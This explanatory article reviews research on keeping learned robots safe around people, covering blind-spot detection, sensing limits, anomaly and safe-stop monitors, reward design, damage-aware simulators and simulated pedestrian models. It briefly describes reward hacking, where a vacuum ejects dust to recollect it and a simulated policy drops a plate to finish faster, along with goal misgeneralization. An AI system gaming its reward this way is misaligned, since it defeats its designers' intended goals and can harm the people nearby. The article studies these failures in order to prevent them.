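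The near-perfect scores come from randomly selected situations, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues call unrealistic. For a delivery robot, selecting situations this way would mean putting it in front of people at random, at full speed. Scores are much lower with realistic feedback because it seldom includes the dangerous states. Demonstrations contain few close encounters with bad fruit because a good player avoids it, and a supervisor interrupts the program before it gets close.

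The researchers compared the Dawid–Skene algorithm with two simpler ways of handling the labels. Majority voting takes each state's most common label, which fails when 49 of the 50 labels are "acceptable". The other passes all the labels to the classifier unprocessed. With random situations, the algorithm beat both. With demonstrations and a lenient expert, it only matched majority voting.

How the program performs when it uses the warnings matters more for safety. In Flappy Bird with a lenient expert, a program that never asked for help scored −316, and one that always asked scored about 13. A program trained on corrections asked 14% of the time and scored −125, recovering 58% of the difference between never and always asking. But the program trained on judged demonstrations scored −373, worse than never asking. Because the review had marked the opening states as safe, the program did not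 ask for help there and flew too high. A blind-spot detector trained on the wrong situations can therefore give false reassurance.

### What the 2020 version adds

The longer study drops the assumption that the expert plays perfectly. In Catcher, an expert who chose any acceptable action produced more varied labels, and the algorithm's accuracy in sorting safe states from blind spots rose from 48% to 93%. But the program's score fell from 45 to −10 because the algorithm underestimated how common blind spots were. This raised the threshold, so the program asked for help 15% of the time instead of 29%. The researchers improved the result by collecting a third of the labels from perfect play, to estimate how common blind spots are, and the rest from acceptable play.

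Another addition helps when supervisors interrupt too early for the program to learn about the worst states. The program uses the corrections to estimate how states follow one another, then extends each warning a few steps ahead, to states it would have reached without the interruption. In Catcher this worked about as well as letting the program make its mistakes, which would be unacceptable with people nearby. Adding some corrections to a fixed set of demonstrations also improved the results in both games.

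Neither version involved robots or human supervisors. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect real supervisors to react late, so a robot may attribute a correction to the wrong action. They also note that in continuous state spaces many states will not map neatly to a single observation, so the method would have to group similar ones first. For example, a laser scan with hundreds of distances almost never repeats exactly.

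### Where the information about a person gets lost

A robot can confuse a person with empty space because it has no sensor that could detect them, because its policy never learned to use the signal from such a sensor, or because it detects the person but mistakes them for something else.

Many walking policies have no sensor that could detect a person. *Blind Dexterity* (Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues, 2026) describes joint and balance readings, like those in Zakka and colleagues' policies, as the standard inputs. None of these readings changes when someone steps in front of the robot. *H2 Whole-Body Motion Tracking Policy*, a controller for the Unitree H2 humanoid, takes descriptions of the movements to copy but no information about the surroundings either. The USC PSI Lab has released this controller but run it only in simulation.

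An operator or navigation program may see a person and steer the robot around them, but a command that keeps the robot's centre clear of an obstacle can still send an arm into it. *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (Gadde, Mailk and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such collisions happen when a simulated humanoid is given commands that could lead it through obstacles. Walking with its arms free to move, the robot avoided all collisions in 62% of easy trials and 32% of hard ones when its controller could not see the obstacles. Adding a layer that adjusted the commands using a three-dimensional view of the scene raised these figures to 95% and 91%. The obstacles were objects, so the experiment does not show how well the layer would work around people, who move on their own.

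A robot with a camera can also become blind while working. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, trained a four-legged robot to recognise when its depth images are unreliable, ignore them and continue on joint and balance readings alone. In simulation with badly corrupted images, it crossed 95% to 100% of its courses on ordinary terrain, depending on the terrain type. A version that had not practised walking without images crossed none.

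This clearly helps the robot stay upright, but it may not be an improvement for someone standing in the way, because the robot keeps following its speed command even with no view. One test on the real robot involved blocking the camera, which a person could also do by standing right in front of it.

The policy may instead receive a signal and ignore it. In an empty simulated corridor, the scan is useful only for finding the walls and the door, and nothing rewards the network for responding to the cluster of short distances that a person in the middle would produce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the same effect in image classifiers. A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, so its internal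 summaries of the two overlapped. A standard test for unfamiliar images, applied to those summaries, scored 0.537 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

An occupied corridor and an empty one can produce different raw scans but the same summary in the robot's network. More simulator training can help in this case, provided the simulator contains people, because the information needed to tell the corridors apart is in the scans. The definition of a blind spot therefore has to specify whether it refers to the scanner's data or the network's summary of it.

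Misclassification happens one step later. Li and colleagues point out that a classifier trained only on cars and trucks may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars. A delivery robot whose software knows only walls, boxes and carts would have to label a crouching person as one of them. If it chose "box", it might pass within ten centimetres of the person, as it would with a box. The remedy is to train the classifier on people in many postures. Li and colleagues worked with images rather than robots, so their results show how the error arises but not how often it endangers anyone.

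The three failures can look identical to an observer. *Knowing Their Limits* (2026), an article from the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, mentions a video of a humanoid accidentally kicking a child, who was not seriously hurt. Such a video cannot show whether the controller received no sensor data about the child, did not use the data or misinterpreted it.

### Whether the robot has any clue to its blind spots

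The method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues can generalise only if blind spots correlate with something the robot senses. A car that cannot recognise ambulances can still register size and colour, which the classifier can learn from. The games have such clues built in. Bad fruit falls only on the right-hand side of Catcher, and its horizontal position is one of the program's inputs. The dangerous pipes in Flappy Bird are close to the ground, and their height is also an input.

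A corridor may offer similar clues. Suppose the robot meets a person below the scanner's plane on an average of 1 in 50 passes, and all these people are near office doors, which take up two of the corridor's 20 metres. The chance of meeting someone is then 1 in 5 near the doors and zero elsewhere. If the robot asks for help along those two metres, it asks in time for every person. If people are equally likely to be anywhere, asking along a tenth of the route covers only a tenth of them. The classifier can then do no better than predict 1 in 50 everywhere, so the robot asks for help either all the time or never.

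A clue that people may be nearby can stop being useful when conditions change. A robot that learned to be careful at doors during office hours has learned little about a fire drill, when people fill the whole corridor. A policy that receives only joint and balance readings probably has no such clue before contact, except perhaps the operator's commands.

A robot that can't see an object can still distinguish it from empty space by touching it, as Bhatt and colleagues found with a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot's motors behave somewhat like springs, so when a limb meets resistance, the joint lags behind its commanded position by an amount roughly proportional to the force. The policy receives both the command and the joint's actual position, so it can use the lag as a crude sense of touch. In simulation, the humanoid had to find a football placed at random in an area of 30 by 40 centimetres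 and trap it under one foot. It succeeded in 93% of episodes without seeing the ball. A separate network, given a tenth of a second of the same data, located the ball with an average error of 9.5 centimetres.

So a robot without cameras may still detect people, but only by hitting them. Detecting the contact might still limit how long or how hard it pushes. The information is also less specific than the football result suggests, because each position-estimating network works only for the kind of object it trained on. *SixthSense* (2026), which presents a method for estimating contact forces on humanoids, warns that different contacts on the body can produce nearly identical joint readings. A policy trained to detect a football by contact may be unable to distinguish a person's leg from a chair's.

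### Detecting unfamiliar situations

In much recent work, a monitor learns what normal operation looks like without the expert's labels. It raises an alarm when the robot enters an *out-of-distribution state*, a situation unlike any in training. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that these monitors are essential because robots outside controlled conditions will inevitably meet such situations. The monitors are also practical because nobody has to collect examples of failure. The method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), designed for robots that learn by imitation, needs only a few successful runs.

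Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that anomaly detection does not replace blind-spot detection because it relies on features that look unusual, and in a blind spot those features are missing. The scan of the corridor with the unconscious person is an ordinary scan, so a monitor that reads only that scan has nothing unusual to detect.

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a humanoid's joint and balance sensors 50 times a second. A network trained on normal simulated motion estimates the expected value of each reading and how much it normally varies. The monitor scores each reading by how improbable it is, and raises an alarm if any single reading is far outside its usual range or if the average score across all readings is too high. Three one-minute runs on the real robot set the thresholds, so ordinary differences between the simulator and the robot don't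 cause constant alarms.

On a real Unitree G1, the monitor combined with simple range checks caught 56 of 63 abnormal runs, which included pushes, collisions, extra loads and motor faults. It raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs. The best of the older detectors that Munn and colleagues ran on all the same recordings caught 18. This is strong evidence that a robot can detect disturbances to its movement, though it comes from one robot over a short period.

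The monitor has no camera, so a person half a metre in front of the robot does not affect its score. It also treats any spike during the three minutes of calibration runs as normal. If someone bumped into the robot during calibration, a similar bump later might not set off the alarm.

Other monitors have similar limits. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes one that clearly separates normal walking from walking with an added load or on a slippery floor. These are parameter mismatches, and the monitor would detect a person only if they changed the robot's motion in a similar way. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) describes a method that learns how states normally follow one another, which improves detection by up to 17%. This method could detect a person blocking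 the robot once the robot fails to move forward as expected.

The policy's observations can include what is in front of the robot, but the monitor for imitation-trained robots checks for unfamiliar patterns in the policy's internal summary of those observations. If the policy's network has learned to ignore people, that summary may look familiar even when a person is in view. Li and colleagues' example of dogs and cats shows how badly this can fail. A monitor with its own network, trained on the raw scans, would not inherit the policy's weakness.

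### Knowing whether the robot can stop

An alarm is useful only if the robot has a safe response, and for a humanoid even stopping can be dangerous. Cutting the power makes it collapse, so an emergency stop has to bring it to a stable standing pose. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that uses the robot's current state to predict whether a stop would succeed. They recorded a G1 humanoid picking up an object, carrying it and putting it down. They then copied the recorded states into a simulator, triggered a stop from each one and noted whether the robot fell or hit something. They trained the monitor on those results, with extra samples from the states where it had made the largest errors.

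In five new runs of the real robot, the monitor identified 94.1% of the states from which a stop would fail and 70.0% of those from which a stop would succeed. The second figure means frequent false alarms, which Sun and colleagues accept because a missed danger is worse. They argue that the monitor can meet SIL 2, an industrial standard for the reliability of safety functions, because a stricter threshold catches over 99% of unsafe states. That result comes from simulation, and the real-robot figure of 94.1% is lower.

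The monitor is also specific to one known task and workspace. In most of the failed simulated stops, the robot's legs were still and its upper body hit something while moving into the standing pose. The same movement could hit a worker leaning over the conveyor, but a monitor trained in a workspace without people would not have learned to predict that collision. Sun and colleagues saw a similar problem when they raised the friction of the simulated floor beyond the training range. The share of unsafe states the monitor recognised fell from 89% to 75%, because the robot tripped in ways that had not occurred in training.

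Robots that do sense people can respond to uncertainty with something gentler than a full stop. *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a robot moving through a crowd switch to conservative collision avoidance whenever its policy is uncertain about which action to take. This helps with unusual pedestrians, but if a policy has learned from thousands of simulated pedestrians to brush past people at full speed, its uncertainty will be low and the robot won't switch.

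## Harm that training never penalised

A robot can detect a person and still drive into them. Suppose the delivery robot has a new scanner that reliably detects people, and two routes to the door. Route A runs past the offices and takes 10 seconds, while route B goes round the back and takes 14. Reaching the door earns 100 points and each second subtracts 1, with no discounting. Route A scores 90 and route B scores 86, so the robot learns to take route A.

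The engineers now add a rule that hitting a person costs K points. If the chance of a collision on route A is p, and nobody uses route B, the expected scores are:

route A: 90 − pK  route B: 86

In a simulator without people, p is zero, so route A scores 90 whether K is ten or ten million, and training produces the same policy as before. In the real building, p might be 2%, which would make route B the better choice for any K above 200. But the robot has finished learning by then, and its trained policy does not use the reward function while driving.

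The penalty works only if the simulator contains people in roughly the right numbers, because the robot switches to route B only when the penalty K exceeds 4/p, where p is the chance of a collision per trip on route A. With a penalty of 1,000, p must be above 0.4%. If the robot hits people on only 0.1% of simulated trips, it still takes route A, even though the real rate is 2%.

Engineers could instead penalise contact with anything and fill the simulated building with boxes. The robot would then avoid people too, but only as strongly as it avoids boxes. If it loses 10 points for hitting a box, a 2% risk of a collision lowers route A's expected score by only 0.2 points. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points would protect people better, but the robot would also take long detours around boxes.

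When the simulator includes the harmful event, penalising it in training changes how the real robot behaves. *HydroShear* (2026) describes robots that learned in simulation to push a peg into a socket, guided by soft touch sensors. Policies trained without a contact penalty repeatedly pressed too hard and damaged the sensors' membranes, while those trained with one made controlled contact.

### Treating the reward as evidence

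Some robots do use a reward function while they operate. A planner, for example, compares possible paths before moving. If its reward function includes a penalty for hitting people, it could apply that penalty to the first person it detects, even if no people were present during testing. The danger with such a robot is that its designer may have forgotten to include the penalty.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She rewards speed and discourages driving on grass. In the real world the robot meets lava, which her reward function does not cover, and drives straight through it.

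They solve this by treating the written reward as evidence about what Alice wanted in the environment she had in mind. That environment had no lava, so a reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there. Her omission of lava is therefore not evidence that she considers it safe.

To make this precise, let φ(ξ) list the features of a path ξ, such as the seconds it takes and the lava squares it crosses. A reward function is a set of weights w, and the path's reward is w·φ(ξ). Alice writes the weights w̃, but her true preferences are w\*. The method assumes that she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment M̃:

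P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature list of the paths the robot would take in training if it followed w̃, and β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for her true preferences:

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) exp(β w\*·φ̃) / Z(w\*)

P(w\*) is the probability before seeing her reward function, and Z(w\*) adds up the exponential over every reward function she could have written.

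For the delivery robot, the features might be whether it reaches the door, how many seconds it takes and how many people it strikes. In an empty building, φ̃ is (1, 10, 0), and the last number is zero for every other possible path too. The weight on striking people is therefore multiplied by zero throughout the formula and drops out. The engineers' reward function leaves the robot as uncertain about that weight as it was before.

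The robot then uses this uncertainty to plan cautiously. It draws a sample of plausible weights and chooses the path with the best worst case:

ξ\* = argmax over ξ of [ min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ) ]

Suppose the sample contains three weights for striking a person, +1,000, 0 and −1,000, and someone is blocking route A. Route A would score 1,090, 90 or −910, and route B scores 86 in every case. The average for route A is still 90, so a robot that planned by averages would drive into the person. The cautious robot plans by the worst case, which is −910 for route A, so it takes route B.

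Computing Z exactly is impractical because each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of reward functions. The other treats the behaviour that w̃ produces in training as expert demonstrations and infers the preferences behind them.

Inverse Reward Design tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland, whose training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. Lava appeared only in the test maps, where it covered 5% of the area. In the simplest version, the robot had a sensor reading for lava. In a harder version, each square produced 50 numbers that depended on its terrain, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of safe terrain. Robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally.

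Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer based the reward on the output of a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, and then little in the reward made the planner cautious. A delivery robot that mistakes a crouching person for a box has the same problem.

### What inverse reward design leaves unsolved

The cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. A delivery robot might avoid the person waiting for the parcel. The method also assumes that a weighted sum of known features can express the true reward, and that the designer's mistakes follow a simple random pattern. Consistently forgetting about people does not fit that pattern well.

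A policy already trained with RL can't use the method directly because it does not plan. Engineers would have to train the policy against the worst plausible reward, which again requires a simulator that includes people.

Later work reduces the burden on the designer in other ways. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the true reward need not be among those the designer can choose from, so the robot can consider a penalty that the designer had no way to write. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then inferred a common reward from them. They tested this approach in user studies on a grid world and on motion planning for a robot arm.

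*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method in which the robot looks for environments where its current reward fails and shows them to the designer. In a simplified driving simulator, the method tended to propose edge cases. It could remind an engineer to account for people in corridors, but only if the program that generates the environments can include people.

### A simulator that keeps track of damage

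Engineers can also make the simulator register harm, so that they don't have to foresee each kind. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) does this for household robots by adding a health value to the simulated state of the robot and of each object. Health starts at 100 and only goes down. If an object has several rigid parts, its health is that of the most damaged part. Engineers can give the policy these health values as input, subtract damage from the reward, or end a training run when something breaks.

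Mechanical damage depends on the contact forces on a link and on how the link is accelerating. The software splits each force into a part along the acceleration and a part at right angles to it, then adds up the sizes of each kind to get F∥ and F⊥. The first mostly reflects knocks and drops, and the second mostly reflects squeezing and steady pressure. The load ε and the damage d at each step are:

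ε = αF∥ + βF⊥  d = Λ max(ε − E, 0)

E is the load the link can bear without damage, Λ sets how fast damage builds up above that load, and α and β set the sensitivity to each kind of force. The published settings for a plate are α = 1, β = 0.5, E = 50 and Λ = 10. A knock of 58 newtons gives a load of 58 and removes 80 points of the plate's health in one step. Squeezing it with the same force gives a load of 29 and does no damage. Similar threshold formulas cover heat, cold and spilled liquid, but only in one of the two simulators the software supports, because the other does not model temperature or fluids.

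The benchmark has 32 tasks, 17 in one simulator and 15 in the other, based on 21 designs. The tasks include shelving a cereal box among glass bottles, pouring water near a laptop and putting wood on a fire. A robot can finish most of them by either a risky shortcut or a slower, safer method.

In the plate task, the robot starts with a plate above a counter and has to put it down on a target. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on the task reward alone, which rises as the plate gets closer to the target. It learned to drop the plate, since falling is quick, and almost never finished without damage. A second policy used the reward

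r = R_task − w(d_mech + d_therm + d_fluid)

with w set to 2, and finished safely more than 80% of the time. The damage penalty also improved policies that had first learned from human demonstrations. Safe completion rose from 20% to 100% when moving a cup of water, and from 13% to 33% when shelving the cereal box. The simulator contained the plate all along, so the only thing missing was a cost for breaking it.

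The researchers also tested GR00T, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They did not train it further on the tasks.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Attach camera to tripod | 8% | 4% |
| Open microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Pick up scrubber | 28% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Open single door | 92% | 32% |
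| Turn on microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Move item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Turn on stove | 88% | 8% |

"Without damage" is a strict standard, but small scrapes do not explain the whole gap. In the microwave-door task, average health over the run was only about 34 out of 100. *OopsieVerse* reports in its appendix that a second model, π0, succeeded in 17.5% of its attempts at the last four tasks in the table, and in none of them safely.

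For the real-robot test, the researchers trained two policies in simulation to imitate human demonstrations of shelving and pouring. One learned from demonstrations people recorded without seeing the health values. For the other, the researchers removed every demonstration in which any object's health fell below 95. Each policy then made 20 attempts on a Franka Panda arm. The filtered policy behaved unsafely in 15% of attempts, compared with 75% for the unfiltered one. Their completion rates were similar, at 75% for the filtered policy and 70% for the other. The filtered policy poured further from the laptop and made room on the shelf by pushing a box of crackers instead of glass bottles.

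This is good evidence that information about simulated damage can make a real robot safer. The experiment does not test the damage penalty on real hardware, because both policies learned by imitation. The researchers also had to judge safety by eye, because a real wine bottle has no equivalent of the simulator's health value.

Someone must also choose the damage settings for each object. In *Damage Risk Quantification for Robot Collisions Using Vision-Language Models*, Kiemel, Öztop and Asfour explored whether AI models could help. They showed models 100 images of objects or substances about to collide with a robot and asked for risk scores from 0 to 10. The scores were plausible across eight categories of object but differed between models.

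### From broken plates to injured people

OopsieVerse does not model injury to people. Its tasks involve risks of damage to objects and to the robot, and its published settings for mechanical damage cover the robot and 17 household objects. A policy could finish every task with perfect health scores without learning anything about how to treat a person.

If an engineer added a human figure as one more object, the results would make little sense. Under the default settings (E = 30, Λ = 0.1, and α and β both 1), a steady push of 100 newtons would reduce the figure's health by 7 points per simulation step, bringing it to zero in 15 steps, a fraction of a second. Yet *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses limits that put the onset of pain on the forearm at about 100 newtons.

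Better settings would need data from people. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) measured contact limits on 112 volunteers, because most of the limits in the technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people were based on unverified data. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* covers 29 body parts in 40 men. The average force at which pain began ranged from 24 newtons at the most sensitive place to 107 at the least sensitive, with standard deviations of 17 and 66. A single threshold per body part would therefore be wrong for many people, and we can infer little about children from a study of men.

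Pain thresholds also depend on the type of contact. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* puts the typical threshold for an impact at about twice that for pinching. These studies measure pain, which is a cautious stand-in for injury but doesn't account for harm from a fall after a light push.

The simulated body also has to respond to contact. He and colleagues built one for robot-assisted bathing, with soft tissue and joints that move when the robot pushes them, and matched its response to measurements on a medical manikin. They set the force limits at 35% of published pain thresholds, which gives 35 newtons for the arm and 21 for the abdomen. A controller that chose among scripted movements completed the task in 72.9% of 140 trials, but did so within the force limits in only 56.4% of the 140. The second figure falls to 35.0% if the limits are set at 20% of the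 pain thresholds, and rises to 72.1% if they are set at 100%.

Unlike He and colleagues, who only evaluated controllers, Williams, Peiros and colleagues (2026) trained a policy, described in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning*. The policy was trained to roll an injured person from their front onto their back, with penalties for bending or twisting the spine. The simulated person had realistic weight and 21 directions of joint movement. On five test bodies modelled on real people, the policy completed 85.3% of rolls and met the safety limits in 70.2%.

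When the researchers retrained the policy without the spine penalty, it still completed 59.1% of rolls, but none safely. The average bend in the spine doubled, from 7.6 to 15.4 degrees. Of the results here, this one shows most clearly what a penalty can do when the simulator includes the person it is meant to protect.

A second penalty, for moving an injured joint, had almost no effect on people with all their limbs. The policy pushed only on the trunk, so it could not control how the arms and legs swung. Penalising harm does not help if none of the robot's available actions would avoid it. The whole study took place in simulation, with forces applied directly to the body rather than by a robot arm.

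Simpler stand-ins for people may be enough for some kinds of harm. *ContactRL* (2025) replaces the human hand with a flat plate weighing half a kilogram and sets a force limit of 50 newtons. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) gives a humanoid a simulated partner with a solid body, so each touch produces a force that the reward can include. *GentleHumanoid* leaves out the body. During training, virtual springs pull on or resist the robot's arms, as a person might, and the robot loses reward if the force goes too far above a set limit.

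GentleHumanoid tested three policies on a real Unitree G1 by pushing the robot's wrist with a force gauge. A policy trained without outside forces needed a peak of 25 newtons before the arm moved, and one trained to withstand strong pulls on its hands needed 51. The GentleHumanoid policy, with its limit set to 10 newtons, gave way at between 5 and 15. The policy trained against strong forces therefore resisted a person about twice as hard as the one trained without any, although random shoves in training may help a robot keep its balance when someone leans on it.

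A penalty can work without a complete person in the simulator, but the simulator must include the event that causes the harm. Springs can represent someone pulling on an arm, but not someone stepping out of an office.

### Reward hacking and wrong goals

Unpenalised harm resembles two better-known failures. One is *reward hacking*, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes as an agent doing well by the reward its designers wrote and badly by the one they intended. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect it again. That trick works during training, where an engineer watching the machine would see it.

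In an empty building, Route A is the better route under both the intended reward and the written one, so it involves no such trick. An engineer could watch every training run without seeing anything wrong. The dropped plate is an intermediate case, because an engineer could have seen the robot drop it, but the simulated plate did not break.

The other failure is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy learns a goal that works in training but is wrong afterwards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that earns a reward only for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was closely associated with the end of the level, so the agent learned to go to the end and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. The delivery robot could fail in the same way if the engineers added people and a penalty but always placed the people on the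 left. It would learn to keep right and would hit a real person standing there.

The boundary is less clear when the engineers write a penalty for hitting people but train the robot in an empty building. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces goal misgeneralization to training in which several reward functions produce similar behaviour, so that nothing separates the intended one from the rest. In an empty building the penalty never applies, so the robot learns the same policy with or without it. The robot's later collision with a person still counts as goal misgeneralization if the penalty was in the code, and as the result of a badly specified reward if it was not.

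After an accident, engineers with access to the training records can find the right repair by scoring a recording of the collision with the original reward function. If the robot loses no points for hitting the person, the reward function needs a new term that penalises it, and the simulator needs to include people so that the term can apply. If the robot does lose points, the engineers should check whether it ever hit simulated people in training. If it never did, the penalty may have had no effect on what it learned. If it did, the simulated people may have stood or moved too predictably.

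## Simulated pedestrians and the assumptions built into them

Engineers who add simulated people to the delivery robot's corridor must choose a *human behaviour model*, the rule or learned program that moves them. The model is *reactive* if the simulated people respond to what the robot does, and *non-reactive* if they walk as though the robot were not there. The robot learns whatever earns the most reward among these people, including habits that work only because of how the model moves them.

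Most of the evidence comes from research on robots that drive through crowds, where simulated people are standard. *NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) lists seven earlier simulators and benchmarks for this research. Five of them use one of two hand-written rules to move their pedestrians, or offer both.

### The social force model

Helbing and Molnár published the social force model in 1995. It treats a walker as a particle that its goal pulls forward and everything else pushes away. In a common simplified form, the acceleration of person i is:

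aᵢ = (v⁰eᵢ − vᵢ)/τ + Σⱼ A exp(−gᵢⱼ/B) nᵢⱼ

The first term pulls person i toward the velocity they want, with speed v⁰ and direction eᵢ, correcting their present velocity vᵢ over a time of about τ. The second term adds a push away from every other body j, and similar terms do the same for walls. The gap between the two bodies is gᵢⱼ, and nᵢⱼ is the direction from j to i. A sets the strength of the push, and B sets how quickly it fades with distance.

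If the simulated people can see the robot, it pushes on them as other bodies do. Suppose a person wants to walk at 1.4 metres per second, with τ = 0.5 seconds, A = 10 metres per second squared and B = 0.4 metres. When the robot stands directly in the way, the person stops at a gap of 51 centimetres, where the push equals the pull of 2.8 metres per second squared. If the robot then creeps forward at 0.5 metres per second, the person walks backwards at the same speed, with a gap of 39 centimetres. The robot can drive this person down the whole corridor without touching them. A real person might stand still, trip, or put a hand on the robot to stop it.

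### Reciprocal collision avoidance

The other rule is *optimal reciprocal collision avoidance*, or ORCA, which van den Berg and colleagues published in 2011. It works with velocities instead of forces. For two discs A and B, with positions p and radii r, the *velocity obstacle* is the set of relative velocities that would make them collide within the next T seconds:

VO = { v : |p_B − p_A − tv| < r_A + r_B for some t between 0 and T }

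If the present relative velocity v_A − v_B lies in this set, a collision is coming. Let u be the smallest change that would bring the relative velocity to the edge of the set, and let n be the outward direction at that point. A makes half the change and leaves the other half to B, so A's new velocity v has to satisfy:

(v − (v_A + u/2)) · n ≥ 0

Each neighbour adds one such condition. A takes the velocity that satisfies them all while staying as close as possible to the one it would prefer in an empty room.

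Suppose a person walking at 1.4 metres per second is heading straight for the delivery robot, which is driving at 2 metres per second. They are six metres apart and each has a radius of 30 centimetres. The smallest change that avoids a collision is about 0.34 metres per second sideways, so each should contribute half of that, 0.17 metres per second.

If the robot ignores its half of the correction and drives straight on, at the next step the two are still on a collision course, and the simulated person makes half of the remaining correction. At four steps per second, the person makes about nine-tenths of the whole correction within a second. If the radii include a small safety margin, the robot gets past without turning.

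The rule depends heavily on both sides following it. *KinematicRL* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes the opposite case, in which a robot steered by ORCA moved among five ORCA pedestrians who could not see it. The robot made its half of each correction, but the pedestrians did not make theirs. It collided in 42% of 500 simulated episodes, and its closest distance to a person averaged three millimetres.

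### How an assumption becomes a habit

Under both rules, each person notices the robot at once, knows its exact position and speed, wants to avoid it and can. Real pedestrians do not always behave this way. Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Ratatouille*, drove a robot around a university campus for 11 hours and met people who deliberately blocked its path, walked alongside it, stood talking in groups or looked at their phones.

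A collision penalty is as useless in a simulator where people always yield as it is in an empty building. Suppose the delivery robot loses 3 points if it waits for someone to cross and 1,000 if it hits them. If everyone in the simulator steps aside, the robot never loses points by driving on, so it learns to push through. If 2% of the people in the real building fail to notice the robot, it will hit one person in 50 and lose an average of 20 points per encounter.

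The shape of the simulated people also matters. Robots with a flat laser scanner usually carry it 10 to 20 centimetres above the floor, where it detects a person's shins but misses the shoes, which can stick out 20 to 30 centimetres in front of the ankle. Most simulators represent a person as a single disc. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) trained one network among discs and an identical one among people with moving legs and shoes, then tested both among people with legs.

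With the network trained on discs, the robot reached its goal in 73.1% of runs, compared with 95.1% with the other network. It drove into someone in front of it or into a fixed obstacle in 24.5% of runs, compared with 3.3%. When someone stood in front of it, it stopped only 2.9% of the time, compared with 32.4%. These figures come from simulation, but they show that a small change in the simulated people can make a fairly safe robot much more dangerous.

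### Training with an invisible robot

In *ghost mode*, the simulated pedestrians avoid each other but walk as if the robot did not exist, so only the robot can prevent a collision with them. Vaglio and colleagues use it to make the robot dodge people instead of waiting for them to step aside. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026) also use it in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, so that the robot takes "full responsibility" for avoiding people.

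The two teams overlap and work mainly at the University of Siena. Both use the headed social force model, which adds a body direction that turns gradually towards the net force. Both make the robot visible again for testing because real people react to robots.

Researchers differ on whether the penalty for colliding with a person should depend on how the collision happens. Van Der Meer and colleagues subtract 0.5 points for any collision with a person, ten times the penalty for hitting an obstacle. Vaglio and colleagues subtract 50 points for an *active* collision, in which the robot is moving and the person is within 1.5 metres in a 90-degree sector ahead. They subtract only 3.5 points for any other contact, which they call *passive*. Their robot therefore has little incentive to avoid someone approaching from the side, even though that person cannot see it. They also reward the robot for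 stopping when someone is close in front.

The table compares their policies with two planners that don't use learning. The dynamic window approach tries out the speeds the robot can reach and picks the best, treating people like any other obstacle. DRA-MPPI samples many possible paths and estimates the risk of hitting someone on each.

| Tests by | Controller | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
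|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaglio and colleagues | Trained in ghost mode | 95.1% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Vaglio and colleagues | Dynamic window approach | 77.7% | 2.1% | 20.1% |
| Van Der Meer and colleagues | Trained in ghost mode | 94.2% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Van Der Meer and colleagues | Dynamic window approach | 67.9% | 0.0% | 32.1% |
| Van Der Meer and colleagues | DRA-MPPI | 79.6% | 1.9% | 18.5% |

The policies trained in ghost mode, where simulated pedestrians cannot see the robot, did well in the tests. But neither team reports a comparison policy trained with a visible robot, so the tests do not show how much ghost mode contributed. The test pedestrians could also see the robot, so a run without a collision does not show whether the robot avoided them or they avoided it.

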